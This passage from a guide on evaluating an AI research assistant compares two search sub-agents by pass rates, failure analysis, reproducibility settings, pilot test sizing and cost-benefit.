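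| pass^4 | 46.3% (41 to 52) | 53.0% (47 to 59) |
| Severe failures | 5 runs, on 2 tasks | None (upper limit about 1%) |
| Cost per answer | $0.40 | $0.43 |

The intervals for the two success rates overlap, but the decision should be based on the interval for the gain, which accounts for the pairing.

A histogram shows how the successes fall across the 300 tasks. Each block stands for about ten tasks.

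| Successful runs out of 4 | Old searcher | New searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | █████ 51 | ████ 42 |
| 1 | ███ 26 | ██ 21 |
| 2 | ███ 30 | ███ 27 |
| 3 | █████ 54 | █████ 51 |
| 4 | ██████████████ 139 | ████████████████ 159 |

The new searcher still gives mixed results on 99 tasks, a third of the total, compared with 110 for the old one. Most of its benefit comes from 20 more tasks on which the assistant now succeeds every time.

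The report should also describe the worst tasks. With the new searcher, the assistant fails all four runs on 42 tasks. Suppose 27 of these need pages that neither searcher can open, and 11 have no obvious common cause. The other four are questions about years BC that the old searcher always got right. The developers can fix these four failures by adding a field to the template, but they should test the fix on new questions of this kind and on a sample of the other tasks.

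They should check the answer keys before blaming the assistant. When Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, several that no agent had solved turned out to have faults such as outdated software or unclear instructions. After the repairs, none remained unsolved.

Some successes are worth checking too. Sediqin and colleagues checked 84 passing results on a benchmark of professional tasks, and only 19 met all four of their requirements. The requirements included a pass that the benchmark's own scorer could reproduce, a traceable source for the answer and a stable result over five runs.

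The report ends with the configuration, so that another team can repeat the test.

| Setting | What the report records |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 questions sampled from users' requests, list version 3.0 |
| Runs | 4 per task with each searcher, alternating, 16 to 20 November 2026 |
| Sub-agents | Exact model, prompt version, temperature and tools for the planner, both searchers and the writer |
| Search | Provider, region and saved copies of all results |
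| Limits | 120 seconds per question, no automatic retries |
| Scorer | Judge's model and instructions, plus 200 answers marked by people |
| Code | Version of the scaffold and of the analysis program |

These details also show when old results are still usable. Under Terminal-Bench's rule for its own updates, a change to the tasks or the agent's environment requires new runs, a change to the scorer requires only rescoring the saved runs, and a change to the documentation requires neither. By this rule, the developers can't compare the new searcher with last year's results for the old one if the task list or time limit has changed.

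### Starting with fifty tasks

The full evaluation costs about $3,400, with about $1,000 for the 2,400 runs and $2,400 for writing 300 tasks at $8 each. A small team that can't afford this can start with 50 tasks and run each one twice with each searcher. Those 200 runs cost about $83, and writing the tasks costs another $400.

The standard error of the gain in this pilot is 5.2 points, so the interval extends about 10 points on either side. That is too wide to justify approving the new searcher, but narrow enough to reveal a large loss, such as 15 points. The pilot also exposes faulty tasks and frequent outages, and gives rough estimates of the variances for planning the main test. If the pilot reveals no serious problems, the developers can extend the test to 300 tasks with four runs each. They need the nested reruns only if they want to know why the assistant is inconsistent.

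If the developers check for a significant gain halfway through and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. They can avoid this by using the pilot only to plan the test or to abandon the new searcher. If they want to be able to approve it early, they can use a 2.5% level at each check.

The amount of testing worth doing depends on how heavily the assistant is used. At 10,000 questions a month, a 5-point gain prevents 500 failures and saves $1,500, while the new searcher costs an extra $300, so the full evaluation pays for itself in about three months. At 500 questions a month, the net saving is only $60 a month, and recovering the cost would take almost five years. A team with so little usage would do better to run the pilot and read every failure. If it keeps the 50 tasks, it will only have to pay for the runs in its next comparison.
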